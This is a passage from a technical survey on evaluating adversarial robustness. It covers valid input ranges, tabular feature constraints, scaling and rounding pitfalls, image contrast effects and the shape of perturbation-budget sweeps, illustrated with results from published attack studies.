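| Relation | A hostname is no longer than the URL that contains it | No |

Suppose a URL has 30 characters, 20 of them in the hostname, and an attack changes the hostname length to 32 and the URL length to 28. Both values are within their valid ranges, so clipping changes neither, but no URL can be shorter than its own hostname. *A Novel and Practical Universal Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also distinguishes valid ranges from logical and mathematical relations. It reports finding no earlier work on universal perturbations (single changes applied to many inputs) that respected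 the exact mathematical relations between intrusion-detection features.

Attacks can account for relations between features while they run. CAPGD, the gradient attack in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, subtracts a penalty from the loss for every broken rule. For the URL above, the penalty would grow with how far the hostname's length exceeds the URL's. If a rule fixes one feature exactly, such as a total that must equal the sum of its parts, a repair step recalculates that feature. CAPGD also uses APGD's adaptive step size and momentum. A combined attack, CAA, runs CAPGD first and then tries a slower genetic search, MOEVA, on the inputs where CAPGD fails.

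Simonetto and colleagues compared these attacks with LowProFool, which ignores relations, and CPGD, an earlier version of CAPGD. They used an L2 budget of 0.5 and counted every invalid output as a failed attack. The table gives accuracy for three of their 20 combinations of dataset and model.

| Attack | Phishing URLs, TabTransformer | Credit applications, RLN | Botnet traffic, TabNet |
|---|---|---|---|
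| None | 93.6% | 68.3% | 96.1% |
| LowProFool | 93.6% | 68.3% | 96.1% |
| CPGD | 91.9% | 68.3% | 96.1% |
| CAPGD | 10.9% | 0.2% | 96.1% |
| CAA | 8.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

An evaluator who ran LowProFool and discarded its invalid outputs would conclude that the phishing detector was almost perfectly robust. Grini and colleagues warn that ignoring constraints exaggerates a model's vulnerability, while *TabularBench* warns that it exaggerates robustness. Both can be right because they count invalid outputs differently. The model looks too vulnerable if invalid outputs count as successful attacks, and too robust if they count as failures and the attack never tried to satisfy the constraints.

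The low severities that Grini and colleagues measured after filtering don't show that the detectors are safe, because an attack that respected the protocol rules from the start might have found many more valid examples. Even a constraint-aware gradient attack is not always enough. CAPGD had no effect on any of the five botnet detectors, while the genetic search reduced one to zero with its default settings and two more to zero when it ran for ten times as long.

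Unconstrained attacks don't even rank models reliably. In *TabularBench*, which covers more than 200 models, Simonetto and colleagues found no relation between robustness to unconstrained attacks and robustness to constrained ones under standard training.

Some evaluators reduce the weight of unrealistic examples instead of discarding them. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (Silva, Maia and colleagues, 2026) presents AURORA, a tool that gives a successful adversarial example less weight the further it lies from the original, and adds a penalty for broken one-hot columns. As described, however, the penalty applies only beyond a distance threshold, so an impossible record close to the original would still count in full.

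Most gradient attacks on tabular data began as image attacks. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), a review of 53 studies, classifies 13 of 19 gradient attacks as adaptations of image attacks, usually with an added projection or penalty.

### The same ε in different units

For images, the valid range is simple, but a program can still apply it in the wrong units. No error message appears, because an array of numbers doesn't record its scale. Bu, Duan and colleagues (2019), in *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem*, found three scalings in use for ImageNet classifiers alone. Each gives the same ε a different meaning:

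| Scaling of an 8-bit value i | Valid range | ε = 0.03 in 8-bit levels |
|---|---|---|
| i/255 − 0.5 | −0.5 to 0.5 | 7.65 |
| 2i/255 − 1 | −1 to 1 | 3.8 |
| i − mean | 255 wide | 0.03 |

Relative to the input range, ε = 0.03 is half as large on [−1, 1] as on [0, 1], because the range is twice as wide. On [0, 255], it is far too small to change any stored pixel.

Normalisation by colour channel adds another complication, because each channel has its own mean and standard deviation. Suppose the red channel has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25, and the blue channel has 0.4 and 0.20:

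| | Original scale | Red, normalised | Blue, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| White | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Budget | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.15 |

An attack that applies ε = 0.03 directly to the normalised red values is too weak, because it changes the original values by only 0.03 × 0.25 = 0.0075, a quarter of the intended budget.

Clipping the normalised values to [0, 1] does more damage. In the red channel, 0 and 1 correspond to original values of 0.5 and 0.75, so clipping forces every pixel into that range. A black pixel becomes mid-grey, a change of 0.5, which is about 17 times the budget. If the model then makes a mistake, the cause may simply be the damage from clipping.

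This happens when PGD clips to the budget first and then to the supposed range. With correct limits, the order makes no difference in L∞, but with wrong limits the budget and range intervals may not overlap. If PGD clips to the range first, that clip moves the black pixel from −2 to 0, and the budget clip then brings it back to −1.88. The pixel has brightened by the full budget regardless of its gradient. White pixels darken by the full budget in the same way, so the attack mostly lowers the contrast. The same wrong limits can therefore make an attack look far too strong or leave it nearly useless, depending on which clip comes first.

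The simplest remedy is to attack the image on the 0-to-1 scale, as the PyTorch tutorial does, so one ε and one pair of limits apply to every channel. If normalisation is the first step of the model, the gradient passes through it automatically.

### Rounding to 256 levels

In an 8-bit image, neighbouring values are 1/255, or about 0.0039, apart. Rounding to the nearest level moves a pixel by at most half that distance. If an attack moves a pixel from level 100 to 100.4, saving the image rounds it back to 100, while a pixel moved to 100.6 is rounded up to 101.

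Rounding has little effect on an L∞ attack with ε = 8/255, since most of its changes are several levels. It has more effect on an L2 attack on a large image. The ImageNet classifier Inception-v3 takes images with 299 × 299 × 3 = 268,203 values. An L2 change of 0.5 spread evenly over them moves each by about a quarter of a level, which rounding would erase. On a CIFAR-10 image, the same L2 change moves each value by about 2.3 levels and would mostly survive.

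Bu and colleagues measured the loss for 20 published tools, mostly with default settings, by converting each successful adversarial image to whole numbers and testing it again. Some of the results:

| Attack | Dataset | Success before rounding | Success after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, ε = 0.3 | MNIST | 98.61% | 98.58% |
| BIM | ImageNet | 100% | 100% |
| L-BFGS | ImageNet | 100% | 77% |
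| DeepFool | ImageNet | 100% | 23% |
| Carlini and Wagner, L2 | ImageNet | 100% | 10% |

Fourteen of the 20 tools lost some successes, and eight lost more than half. The tools attacked different models, so the figures aren't a fair ranking, but the pattern makes sense because attacks that look for the smallest change leave no margin for rounding, just as FMN left none for a late clip. BIM changes pixels by whole levels, so it has nothing to round. But when Bu and colleagues ran BIM in the software library Foolbox, which by default also searches between the original and adversarial images for a smaller change, it lost 90% of its successes.

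Carlini and Wagner had expected rounding to degrade their examples only slightly. They proposed a repair that changes one pixel at a time by whole levels until the attack works again, and they reported that it never failed. Bu and colleagues confirmed on MNIST that it restored many of the attacks that rounding had broken, without enlarging the perturbations. The 10% in the table is for the attack without this repair.

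Rounding during the attack also helps. In *Walking on the Edge*, Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues (2019) ran their own 20-step attack on ImageNet and succeeded on every image, regardless of how they rounded. The average L2 change was 1.44 when they rounded only at the end and 0.41 when they rounded after every step, because later steps could correct the rounding errors. Adjusting the step lengths to allow for rounding reduced the average to 0.35.

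Rounding can also push a perturbation over the budget. With ε = 0.3, FGSM moves a pixel by 76.5 levels, and rounding that to 77 makes the change 0.302, slightly over the limit. Bu and colleagues used 76/255 instead, which also removed the small loss in the table. The budget and range tests should therefore use the saved image.

Saving an image as a JPEG alters it further, because the format also compresses it. *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images* (2016) found that compression often reversed small FGSM perturbations but not larger ones.

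*Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2018) tested coarser rounding as a defence against attackers who knew about the rounding and replaced it with a smooth approximation when computing gradients. Rounding to only two levels helped substantially on MNIST, where a black pixel raised by 0.3 rounds back to black. Coarser rounding gave no substantial protection on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, so it mainly stops attacks that don't account for it.

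### What an out-of-range attack can show

Invalid inputs can still help diagnose a model's weaknesses. In *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026) perturbed network features within an L∞ budget and clipped each feature separately, but did not enforce relations between features. In most settings, the attack changed more predictions than random noise with the same budget, which suggests that the models are more sensitive to perturbations in some directions than in others. Nassiri and colleagues call this "model-space vulnerability" and say it doesn't show that an attacker could produce network traffic with these features.

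A developer may reasonably want to know how sensitive a model is to invalid inputs, since the validity rules may be incomplete or a later version of the system may accept other inputs. But this sensitivity doesn't measure the stated threat. If the system checks its inputs, it can reject an impossible record before the model classifies it.

An attack that allows out-of-range inputs can understate or overstate a model's robustness on valid inputs, so it does not provide the worst-case bound claimed in another defence of such attacks. A proof does provide one, because a model that provably classifies an input correctly under every change within the budget, valid or not, also does so under every valid change. An attack may miss errors, which makes the measured accuracy too high. Suppose a model's true robust accuracy is 60% on valid inputs and 40% once invalid ones are allowed. An attack on the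 larger set can measure anything from 40% upwards. A result of 50% would understate the model's robustness on valid inputs, and a result of 70% would overstate it.

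## Whether high-contrast images make a model look robust

Networks trained on MNIST resist much larger L∞ budgets than networks trained on CIFAR-10. MNIST images are also mostly black and white, which suggests that the valid range is protecting them. The argument goes like this:

1. A high-contrast image has many saturated pixels, and each of them can move in only one direction.
2. Its feasible set is therefore smaller than that of a low-contrast image with the same ε.
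3. With fewer inputs to choose from, an attacker has fewer ways to cause an error.
4. The model's measured robust accuracy is therefore higher.

The first two steps follow from geometry, but the claim that a smaller feasible set leads to fewer errors is empirical. A perfect attack still succeeds if even one adversarial example within ε of the image lies inside the valid range.

### The saturation experiment

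The most direct test comes from *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, by Ding, Lui and colleagues. They raised the contrast of CIFAR-10 images by applying this formula to every pixel value x:

```
saturated value = ½ + ½ · sign(2x − 1) · |2x − 1|^(2/p)
```

A saturation level p of 2 leaves the image unchanged. Higher levels push pixel values towards 0 or 1, and an infinite level rounds every value to 0 or 1. Levels below 2 pull values towards mid-grey. For example, a pixel at 0.60 moves to 0.72 at level 4, 0.83 at level 8 and 1 at infinity.

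At each saturation level, Ding and colleagues trained one wide residual network in the ordinary way and another by adversarial training with PGD. They tested each network with a ten-step PGD attack (ε = 8/255) on images with the same saturation as its training images.

| Saturation level | Ordinary training, unaltered images | Adversarial training, unaltered images | Adversarial training, robust accuracy |
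|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.8% | 77.5% | 33.0% |
| 2 (original) | 95.0% | 85.4% | 43.2% |
| 4 | 93.8% | 80.4% | 64.0% |
| 8 | 93.3% | 80.4% | 78.1% |
| 16 | 92.9% | 79.9% | 79.4% |
| Infinite | 80.3% | 80.0% | 79.7% |

Up to level 16, saturation barely made the classification task harder for ordinary training, but it nearly doubled robust accuracy.

In the reverse experiment on MNIST, Ding and colleagues blurred the digits to add grey pixels around the strokes. Robust accuracy at ε = 0.3 fell from 95.1% to 83.1% with the widest blur. Rounding the digits to pure black and white raised it to 98.1%. Contrast and robust accuracy therefore rise together, at least under adversarial training, but the valid range may or may not be the reason.

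### Perturbable volume

To measure how much room the range leaves, Ding and colleagues calculated the volume of the feasible set, which they call the perturbable volume. Under an L∞ budget, this is the product of the widths of all the pixels' intervals. The product is too small to write out conveniently, so they report its base-2 logarithm, which is a sum:

```
log2(volume) = Σ log2( min(xᵢ + ε, 1) − max(xᵢ − ε, 0) )
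```

For a CIFAR-10 image at ε = 8/255, if no pixel is near an end of the range, every interval is 16/255 wide and the sum is 3,072 × log2(16/255), or about −12,271. If every pixel is at 0 or 1, every interval is 8/255 wide and the sum is about −15,343. The difference is 3,072, or one bit per pixel value, because the range can at most halve each interval.

Ding and colleagues measured an average of −12,354 bits for the original images and −15,342 bits for the fully saturated ones, so the original images had lost only about 84 of a possible 3,072 bits. Uniformly distributed pixel values would lose about 85. The original MNIST images, by contrast, had already lost about 719 of a possible 784 bits at ε = 0.3.

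Full saturation thus shrinks the volume of the average CIFAR-10 feasible set by a factor of about 2^2,988. The factor is this large only because halvings compound across thousands of pixel values, and it doesn't show whether the lost inputs were useful to an attacker.

In a theoretical example from Ding and colleagues, two tasks use the same images, with the same feasible sets, but differ greatly in how many images are vulnerable. Each image has 3,072 uniformly distributed values, and ε = 8/255. In the first task, the correct label depends on whether the first value exceeds 0.5. An attacker can change the answer only if that value is within ε of 0.5, which is true of about 6% of images. In the second task, the label depends on whether the average of all the values exceeds 0.5. This average is rarely more than 0.02 from 0.5, and an attacker can move it by about 0.03, so nearly every image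 is vulnerable.

The CIFAR-10 measurements also fit the volume explanation badly. Between the original images and level 8, the average logarithm of the volume fell by only 123, to −12,477, while robust accuracy rose by 35 percentage points. Between level 8 and full saturation, the logarithm fell by another 2,865, but robust accuracy rose by only 1.6 points.

Robust accuracy had little room to rise further, because the networks classified only about 80% of unaltered images correctly. But Ding and colleagues also measured how often the attack failed to change the network's prediction, whether or not that prediction was right. This share can reach 100% regardless of accuracy. It rose from 43.6% on the original images to 93.8% at level 8 and 99.2% at full saturation, so about nine tenths of the increase came with the first 4% of the loss in log volume.

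### Letting the attack leave the valid range

Ding and colleagues then tested the volume explanation by running PGD with the same ε but letting it push pixels below 0 and above 1. This gave every image a feasible set of the same volume. If the smaller feasible sets had caused the higher robustness, accuracy on the saturated images should have fallen sharply, towards the accuracy on the original images.

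| Images | Attack inside the valid range | Attack allowed outside it |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, original | 43.2% | 43.0% |
| CIFAR-10, level 4 | 64.0% | 64.0% |
| CIFAR-10, level 16 | 79.4% | 79.4% |
| CIFAR-10, fully saturated | 79.7% | 79.4% |
| MNIST, blurred (5-pixel filter) | 89.6% | 89.9% |
| MNIST, original | 95.1% | 95.1% |
| MNIST, black and white | 98.1% | 96.1% |

The gap between original and fully saturated CIFAR-10 images was 36.5 points with the valid range and 36.4 without it. Ding and colleagues therefore rejected the volume hypothesis. They noted that the result agrees with earlier findings that adversarial examples lie in certain directions rather than in small pockets scattered through the space.

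The black-and-white digits are a partial exception. Without the valid range, their error rate under attack rose from 1.9% to 3.9%, and their lead over the original digits shrank from 3 points to 1. The range does seem to protect a few images when the budget is as large as 0.3 and every pixel is saturated. But it can't explain most of the difference between black-and-white and blurred digits, which was 8.5 points with the range and 6.2 without it.

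Ten-step PGD is not a strong attack by current standards, and a better one might have found more errors outside the valid range. The slight rise in accuracy on the blurred digits shows that the search was imperfect, since a perfect attack would do at least as well with a larger set of inputs to choose from. The comparison also used the same trained networks in both columns, so it can't rule out that the valid range had made adversarial training easier.

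### Distances between classes

Saturation also moves images farther apart, which might make their classes easier to separate. Ding and colleagues measured this separation with an inter-class distance. For each image, they averaged the L2 distances to the nearest tenth of the images in other classes, then averaged the smallest tenth of these results within each class. They did not use L∞ because two images nearly always differ by almost 1 in some pixel.

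Inter-class distance rose steadily with saturation, and robust accuracy mostly rose with it. To test whether distance was the cause, Ding and colleagues moved the pixel values of sharper digits towards mid-grey until their inter-class distance matched that of blurred digits. At a distance of 6.85, robust accuracy was still 89.6% for the blurred digits, 94.9% for the rescaled originals and 98.5% for the rescaled black-and-white digits, so inter-class distance can't be the whole explanation either.

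The same numbers also test the effect of the valid range. Rescaling moved black to about 0.105 and white to about 0.895, so every pixel could now move outwards by 0.105. The rescaled digits therefore had a larger feasible set than the average blurred digit, but their robust accuracy was still almost nine points higher. It was also no lower than that of the black-and-white digits before rescaling, which makes it less likely that the lack of outward room had helped during training.

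### Why two well-separated values help

A better explanation is that a network can undo small changes if the pixel values it expects are far apart. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) studies a simple model of black-and-white images. If every original pixel is 0 or 1, rounding to the nearer value removes any change smaller than 0.5. Even a black pixel pushed out of the valid range to −0.3 goes back to 0. Rounding therefore works whether or not the attacker must stay within the valid range, which fits the out-of-range experiment.

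"Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data" proves that with rounding, a single training example can be enough to learn a robust classifier for high-contrast images, while a linear classifier without rounding needs many more. It also proves that for images whose values follow a bell curve around a class average, robust learning can need roughly √d times as much data as ordinary learning, where d is the number of pixel values. In experiments on MNIST, adding a rounding layer reduced the data a real network needed to learn robustly.

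The explanation also fits Ding and colleagues' finding that robust accuracy rose steeply up to level 8 and then hardly changed. Rounding fails if an attacker can push a pixel across 0.5. With uniformly distributed 8-bit values and ε = 8/255, about 192 of the 3,072 values in an original CIFAR-10 image are close enough to cross. That number falls to about 24 at level 4 and to zero at level 8, where even the two middle 8-bit values, 127 and 128, have moved to 0.375 and 0.625.

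Accuracy on unaltered images supports the same conclusion. At level 8, ordinary training reached 93.3%, so the images still held plenty of detail. Adversarial training reached only 80.4%, about the same as the 80.3% from ordinary training on fully saturated images, which contain only black and white values. The adversarially trained networks may therefore have learned to ignore everything except which side of 0.5 a pixel was on. Ding and colleagues did not look inside the networks to check this.

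Rounding helps much less if the attack comes before it. When Chen and colleagues attacked ordinary CIFAR-10 images and then rounded them to two levels, an adversarially trained network had 38.3% robust accuracy, compared with 79.7% for Ding and colleagues' fully saturated images. The perturbation budget was the same, and accuracy on unaltered images was similar, at 78.4% and 80.0%. The main difference is that Chen and colleagues' attacker could push mid-grey pixels across the rounding threshold. The attacks and training also differed, so the gap is only a rough estimate of the effect of attacking before rounding.

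### Later experiments on contrast

Pan and Zufelt (2020), in *On Intrinsic Dataset Properties for Adversarial Machine Learning*, found a similar pattern in networks without adversarial training. They trained separate networks on images with half, normal and double contrast. On MNIST with no defence, the half-contrast network was about 7 to 8 percentage points less accurate than the others under attack at ε = 2/255, and the gap grew to 33 points under FGSM at 16/255. Higher contrast mostly improved accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 too, although double contrast sometimes did worse than normal contrast at 16/255.

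These results don't show that the valid range matters, because halving the contrast halves the differences between pixels, so a given ε becomes twice as large relative to the picture. Running the attacks without the valid range would have separated the two effects, but Pan and Zufelt did not do this. The evidence for the out-of-range result therefore still comes mainly from Ding and colleagues' experiment.

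In *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, Zhang and Zhu (2019) trained networks on ordinary images and tested them, without any attack, on images saturated with the same formula. Of the CIFAR-10 images that each network had classified correctly before saturation, an ordinary network still got 48.3% right at level 16, and an adversarially trained one got 69.1% right. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, an ordinary network trained on level-16 images reached 92.9% accuracy. Raising the contrast of a deployed model's inputs therefore does not replace training on high-contrast images.

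### Comparing robustness across datasets

A model's robustness on high-contrast images can be real, meaning that no valid change within ε causes an error. Ding and colleagues trained one network on black-and-white MNIST with a method that proves robustness, and its guaranteed robust accuracy was 97%. With the same method, the figure for the original digits was only 62.3%. This difference comes from the images, so it would be a mistake to credit it to the training method or the architecture.

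Saturation matters for any comparison of robustness between MNIST and CIFAR-10. On the same photographs, with the same training method and perturbation budget, changing only the saturation raised robust accuracy from 43.2% to 79.7%. A defence that does well on MNIST may simply have learned to round pixel values, which would help on scanned ballots, since they are mostly black and white, but much less on photographs.

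Using a harder dataset doesn't necessarily prevent high contrast from making a model look robust. Ding and colleagues compared Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, with a version that kept only the outlines. With ordinary training, accuracy was lower on the outlines (88.3%) than on the full pictures (92.7%). Under attack, it was higher on the outlines (86.6%) than on the full pictures (65.3%). Making CIFAR-10 images lighter or darker also changed robust accuracy considerably, but hardly affected ordinary accuracy.

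Datasets also differ in ways other than contrast. *It Is All About Data* (2023), a survey of how data affects robustness, describes work by Shafahi and colleagues that links MNIST's robustness to its simple objects and plain backgrounds. Enlarging the digits to the size of CIFAR-10 images did not remove MNIST's robustness advantage.

At large budgets, a perturbation may also alter what the image shows. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) gives examples from CIFAR-10 and from SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, in which high-contrast images remained recognisable at budgets where low-contrast ones came to look like another class. An evaluator who compares the two kinds of image at such a budget may count some reasonable answers on the low-contrast images as errors.

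## When a larger budget stops lowering accuracy

A budget sweep runs the same attack at several budgets and plots robust accuracy against ε. Accuracy usually falls as ε grows, but some published curves are flat for long stretches, and a few rise. To interpret these curves, we need to know which shapes the true curve can have.

### Nested feasible sets

Increasing ε can add inputs to an image's feasible set but never removes any. An adversarial example at one budget is therefore also one at every larger budget, so true robust accuracy can never rise with ε.

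Accuracy can stay flat as the budget ε grows. Each correctly classified image has a smallest budget at which an adversarial example exists, and accuracy falls only when ε reaches one of these values. For 1,000 test images, the true accuracy curve therefore has at most 1,000 steps. If the images use 8-bit values, raising ε from 8/255 to 8.9/255 changes nothing, because pixels can change only by whole multiples of 1/255.

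Accuracy can also stay flat over a wide range of budgets. If a model rounds each pixel to 0 or 1 and is tested on pure black-and-white images, its true robust accuracy at ε = 0.49 is the same as its accuracy on unaltered images.

Carlini and colleagues tell evaluators to verify that a larger budget "strictly increases attack success rate". This is too strict, since even a perfect attack would fail the test over a range of budgets where its success rate stays constant. Their explanation of the test, that an attack is probably flawed if its success rate ever decreases as the budget grows, is sounder.

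### Limits at 0.5 and 1

At an L∞ budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey one, because no pixel is more than 0.5 away from mid-grey. The classifier assigns this grey image one label, which is wrong for every test image of another class. Robust accuracy therefore can't exceed the share of test images with that label.

CIFAR-10's test set has ten equally large classes, so the limit is 10%. Carlini and colleagues, who describe this limit, say that no model can do better than random guessing at this budget. That is right for balanced classes only. If 90% of the scans in a medical test set show healthy patients, a model that labels the grey image "healthy" could in principle keep 90% accuracy. (With 8-bit images, the limit applies from 128/255, or about 0.502, because no stored value lies exactly halfway between black and white.)

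At ε = 1, every pixel can take any valid value, so the attacker can replace an image with any other. Unless the classifier gives every valid image the same label, some valid image will get a wrong label whatever the true class is, so true robust accuracy is 0.

Accuracy should normally collapse at a much smaller budget. Carlini and colleagues note that L∞ noise of 0.2 makes most CIFAR-10 images unrecognisable, although people can often still read MNIST digits at 0.3. They also report that the median L2 distance from an MNIST digit to the most similar image with a different label is less than 9, so it is not credible to claim a median adversarial distance above 9 for any defence.

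### Overshooting

Measured accuracy can rise as the budget ε grows, even though accuracy under the strongest possible attack cannot, because an attack tests only the points it generates. FGSM generates a single point and always changes every pixel by the full ε, even if a smaller change would work better.

Suppose a one-pixel image has value 0.4 and true class A. The model predicts class B for pixel values between 0.5 and 0.8, and A for all other values. The gradient of the loss is positive, so FGSM brightens the pixel.

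| ε | FGSM's output | Prediction | Does FGSM succeed? | Does an adversarial example exist? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.45 | A | No | No |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | B | Yes | Yes |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | A | No | Yes |
| 0.6 | 1.0 | A | No | Yes |
| 1 | 1.0 | A | No | Yes |

An adversarial example exists at every budget from 0.1 upwards, but FGSM finds one only between 0.1 and 0.4. From 0.6 upwards, clipping sets the pixel to 1.0, so FGSM tests the same point at each of these budgets and fails.

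In a full image, too, every pixel with a non-zero gradient ends up at 0 or 1 once ε is 1 or more, so FGSM's output no longer depends on ε. The measured accuracy then stays constant at the model's accuracy on these black-and-white patterns, while the true robust accuracy is 0.

Overshooting can be harder to notice at smaller budgets. If the model misclassifies 50 new images at a larger ε but correctly classifies 50 that it got wrong at a smaller ε, its accuracy doesn't change.

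### Budgets the attack can't reach

PGD recomputes the gradient at each step, so it is less likely to jump over an adversarial region, but it may not move far enough from the starting image. Ten steps of 2/255 can change a pixel by at most 20/255. If the attack starts from the unaltered image, its runs at ε = 20/255, 32/255 and 64/255 are identical, because no pixel crosses the edge of the budget. An evaluator who plotted accuracy at these three budgets would get a flat line but would have tested only the 20/255 budget.

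A random start makes the runs differ, since the starting points spread out as ε grows, but it doesn't remove the problem. A pixel that starts at the bottom of its interval needs 2ε/α steps of size α to reach the top, which is 64 steps for ε = 64/255 and α = 2/255. Carlini and colleagues give the general rule that the number of iterations an attack needs is proportional to the budget divided by the step size.

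### What a flat stretch can mean

The possible causes call for different checks:

| Cause | Why accuracy stops falling | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy already at its floor | No correctly classified images are left to break | Add smaller budgets, including 0 |
| Ceiling budget reached | The feasible set already contains every valid image | Compare ε with each image's ceiling budget |
| No new boundary within reach | The larger feasible sets hold no adversarial examples for the surviving images | Run stronger attacks with more restarts, or look for a proof |
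| Steps too short | The attack can't travel as far as ε allows | Multiply the number of steps by their size, and measure the change in the final images |
| Overshooting | The attack passes over a region where the model makes errors | Test points nearer the original in the same direction |
| Useless gradients | The gradient is zero or misleading | Run an attack that uses no gradients |

If the classifier uses at least two labels, an adversarial example must exist at the ceiling budget. When the accuracy curve levels off above zero, any accuracy that remains beyond that budget therefore comes from a failure of the attack.

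When a larger budget stops lowering accuracy, this is evidence of the model's robustness only if the larger budget puts no new decision boundary within reach. This cause is also the hardest to confirm, because a stronger attack might still find such a boundary.

### A curve that falls as expected

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Accuracy-robustness Trade-off via Pixel Reweighted Adversarial Training*, trained a CIFAR-10 network with a form of adversarial training that allows smaller changes to less important pixels. They then attacked it with 20-step PGD at increasing budgets:

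| ε | 0 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 | 64/255 | 255/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 83.42% | 43.65% | 10.70% | 0.49% | 0% | 0% |

Accuracy falls with each increase in the budget until it reaches zero, and the curve then flattens because accuracy can go no lower. Zhang and colleagues count this decline to zero as one of several signs that the network does not defeat attacks by producing misleading gradients.

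The runs at the two largest budgets, 64/255 and 255/255, may have been identical. Zhang and colleagues used steps of 2/255 in training but do not state the step size for this sweep. If it was the same, 20 steps from the unaltered image could reach only 40/255, which is below both budgets. This makes no difference here, because accuracy was already below 1% at 32/255. But if a model still had 30% accuracy at that budget, we could not tell from runs with that step size whether perturbations above 40/255 would lower it further.

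An accuracy curve can have the right shape and still overestimate robust accuracy. At a budget of 8/255, AutoAttack lowered the same network's accuracy to 41.74%, about two percentage points below the PGD result.

### A flat curve in medical imaging

Curl, Ampomah and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, attacked four convolutional networks and three vision transformers on four sets of medical images. They used seven attacks and five budgets from 2/255 to 32/255. In the white-box setting, they attacked each model directly. In the black-box setting, they computed the perturbation on one model and tested it on another, which is called a transfer attack. The success rates hardly changed with the budget:

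| Models | Setting | Range of success rates from 2/255 to 32/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional networks | White-box | 93.1–94.1% |
| Convolutional networks | Transfer | 75.5–79.0% |
| Vision transformers | White-box | 99.5–100% |
| Vision transformers | Transfer | 91.4–92.8% |

Curl and colleagues used networks trained on ImageNet without retraining them on medical images. They also counted every misclassified image as a successful attack, even if the model had already misclassified it before the attack. This suggests that many of the errors were there from the start, which is a simpler explanation than their conclusion that attack success is "decoupled" from the size of the perturbation.

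A network that has not learned to distinguish types of tissue will usually be wrong even on unaltered images. One of the datasets has nine tissue classes, so a model that guessed at random would have an attack "success rate" of about 89% at ε = 0. Curl and colleagues do not report accuracy on unaltered images, so it is unclear how much of the success rate comes from such errors.

Some of their other results suggest the same thing. Six of the seven attacks had almost the same average transfer success, between 80.5% and 81.4%, although FGSM takes a single step and some of the others were designed to transfer well. On a set of chest X-rays, the vision transformers had a 100% success rate in both settings, averaged over all budgets. That would mean every transferred perturbation worked on every X-ray, even at 2/255, which would be remarkable.

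A larger budget normally makes transfer attacks more effective. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019) tested eight CIFAR-10 models in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* and found that accuracy under transfer attacks fell as ε increased.

The attacks in the medical study had some effect, since success against the convolutional networks was at least 14 points higher in the white-box setting than under transfer. But white-box curves for undefended networks may also be flat over this range because accuracy has already finished falling before the study's smallest budget, 2/255. In Dong and colleagues' tests, an iterative attack on an undefended CIFAR-10 network needed a median L∞ change of only 0.002, about a quarter of that budget.

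When Dong and colleagues calculate an attack's success rate, they follow the usual practice of excluding images that the model misclassified before the attack. This can change the rate considerably. Suppose a model misclassifies 75 of 100 images before an attack, and the attack adds 18 errors. The success rate is 93% if all errors count, but 72% if it covers only the 25 images that the model originally classified correctly.

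Curl and colleagues sensibly recommend reporting perturbation size and image quality alongside the success rate. But their flat curves don't show that the budget is unimportant. To show that, Curl and colleagues would need to add ε = 0 and several budgets below 2/255, and leave out the images that the models misclassified even without an attack.

### Two flat curves in robot control

Trinh, Akhtar and Azam (2026), in *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword*, attacked three models that control a simulated robot arm from camera images and a written instruction. Instead of accuracy, they measured the share of tasks that the robot completed. Two of their curves are flat:

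| Model | Attack | No attack | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RD-VLA | Ten-step PGD | 89.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | Not reported |
| OpenVLA-OFT | FGSM | 96.5% | 83.8% | 83.5% | 84.5% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Ten-step PGD | 96.5% | 35.2% | 18.2% | Not reported |

RD-VLA's performance had reached its floor by 4/255, so a larger budget could not lower it further. To test whether 4/255 was only just enough, Trinh and colleagues compared the robot's commands under attack with those from runs without an attack. The average difference was 1.51 at 4/255 and 1.54 at 8/255. RD-VLA plans by repeating the same computation several times, and they think the attack drives this process to an "attractor", a state that no longer depends on the size of the perturbation.

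The measurements fit that idea, but they would also fit another explanation, because Trinh and colleagues compared the commands over whole runs. Once an attack has sent the arm off course, the camera records a different scene from the one in the undisturbed run, so the commands would differ even if the attack stopped. That difference needn't grow with ε. Comparing the model's commands for the same camera image under perturbations of different sizes would distinguish the two explanations. Testing budgets below 4/255 would show where the collapse begins.

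OpenVLA-OFT's curve under FGSM is flat for a different reason. FGSM missed damaging perturbations that existed within the budgets. PGD reduced task completion to 35.2% at 4/255 and 18.2% at 8/255, so the flat curve does not show that the model resists larger perturbations about as well as smaller ones. At 16/255, a version of PGD that averaged the gradient over slightly altered copies of the image left the robot unable to complete any task.

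The small rise under FGSM, from 83.5% to 84.5%, is well within the variation between runs. In one of the four groups of tasks, three runs at 8/255 averaged 56.7%, with a standard deviation of 49 points.

Trinh and colleagues attribute the gap between FGSM and PGD to curvature in the loss, which would make the first gradient a poor guide farther from the input and cause FGSM to overshoot. PGD's success supports this explanation, because PGD uses the same kind of gradient but recomputes it after every step of ε/4. The explanation remains a plausible guess, because they have not measured the curvature. PGD's steps are long enough to use the full budget, since ten steps of ε/4 add up to 2.5 times the budget.

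An attack can improve performance that was poor to begin with. In a separate test, a related model picked up a can in only 10% of attempts. FGSM raised its success rate by 28 percentage points and PGD by 33. Trinh and colleagues left this task out of their comparisons because the attack had disrupted behaviour that was already failing. The equivalent mistake with a classifier is to count an image as robust when the model originally got it wrong and the attack corrected it.

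### Keeping successes

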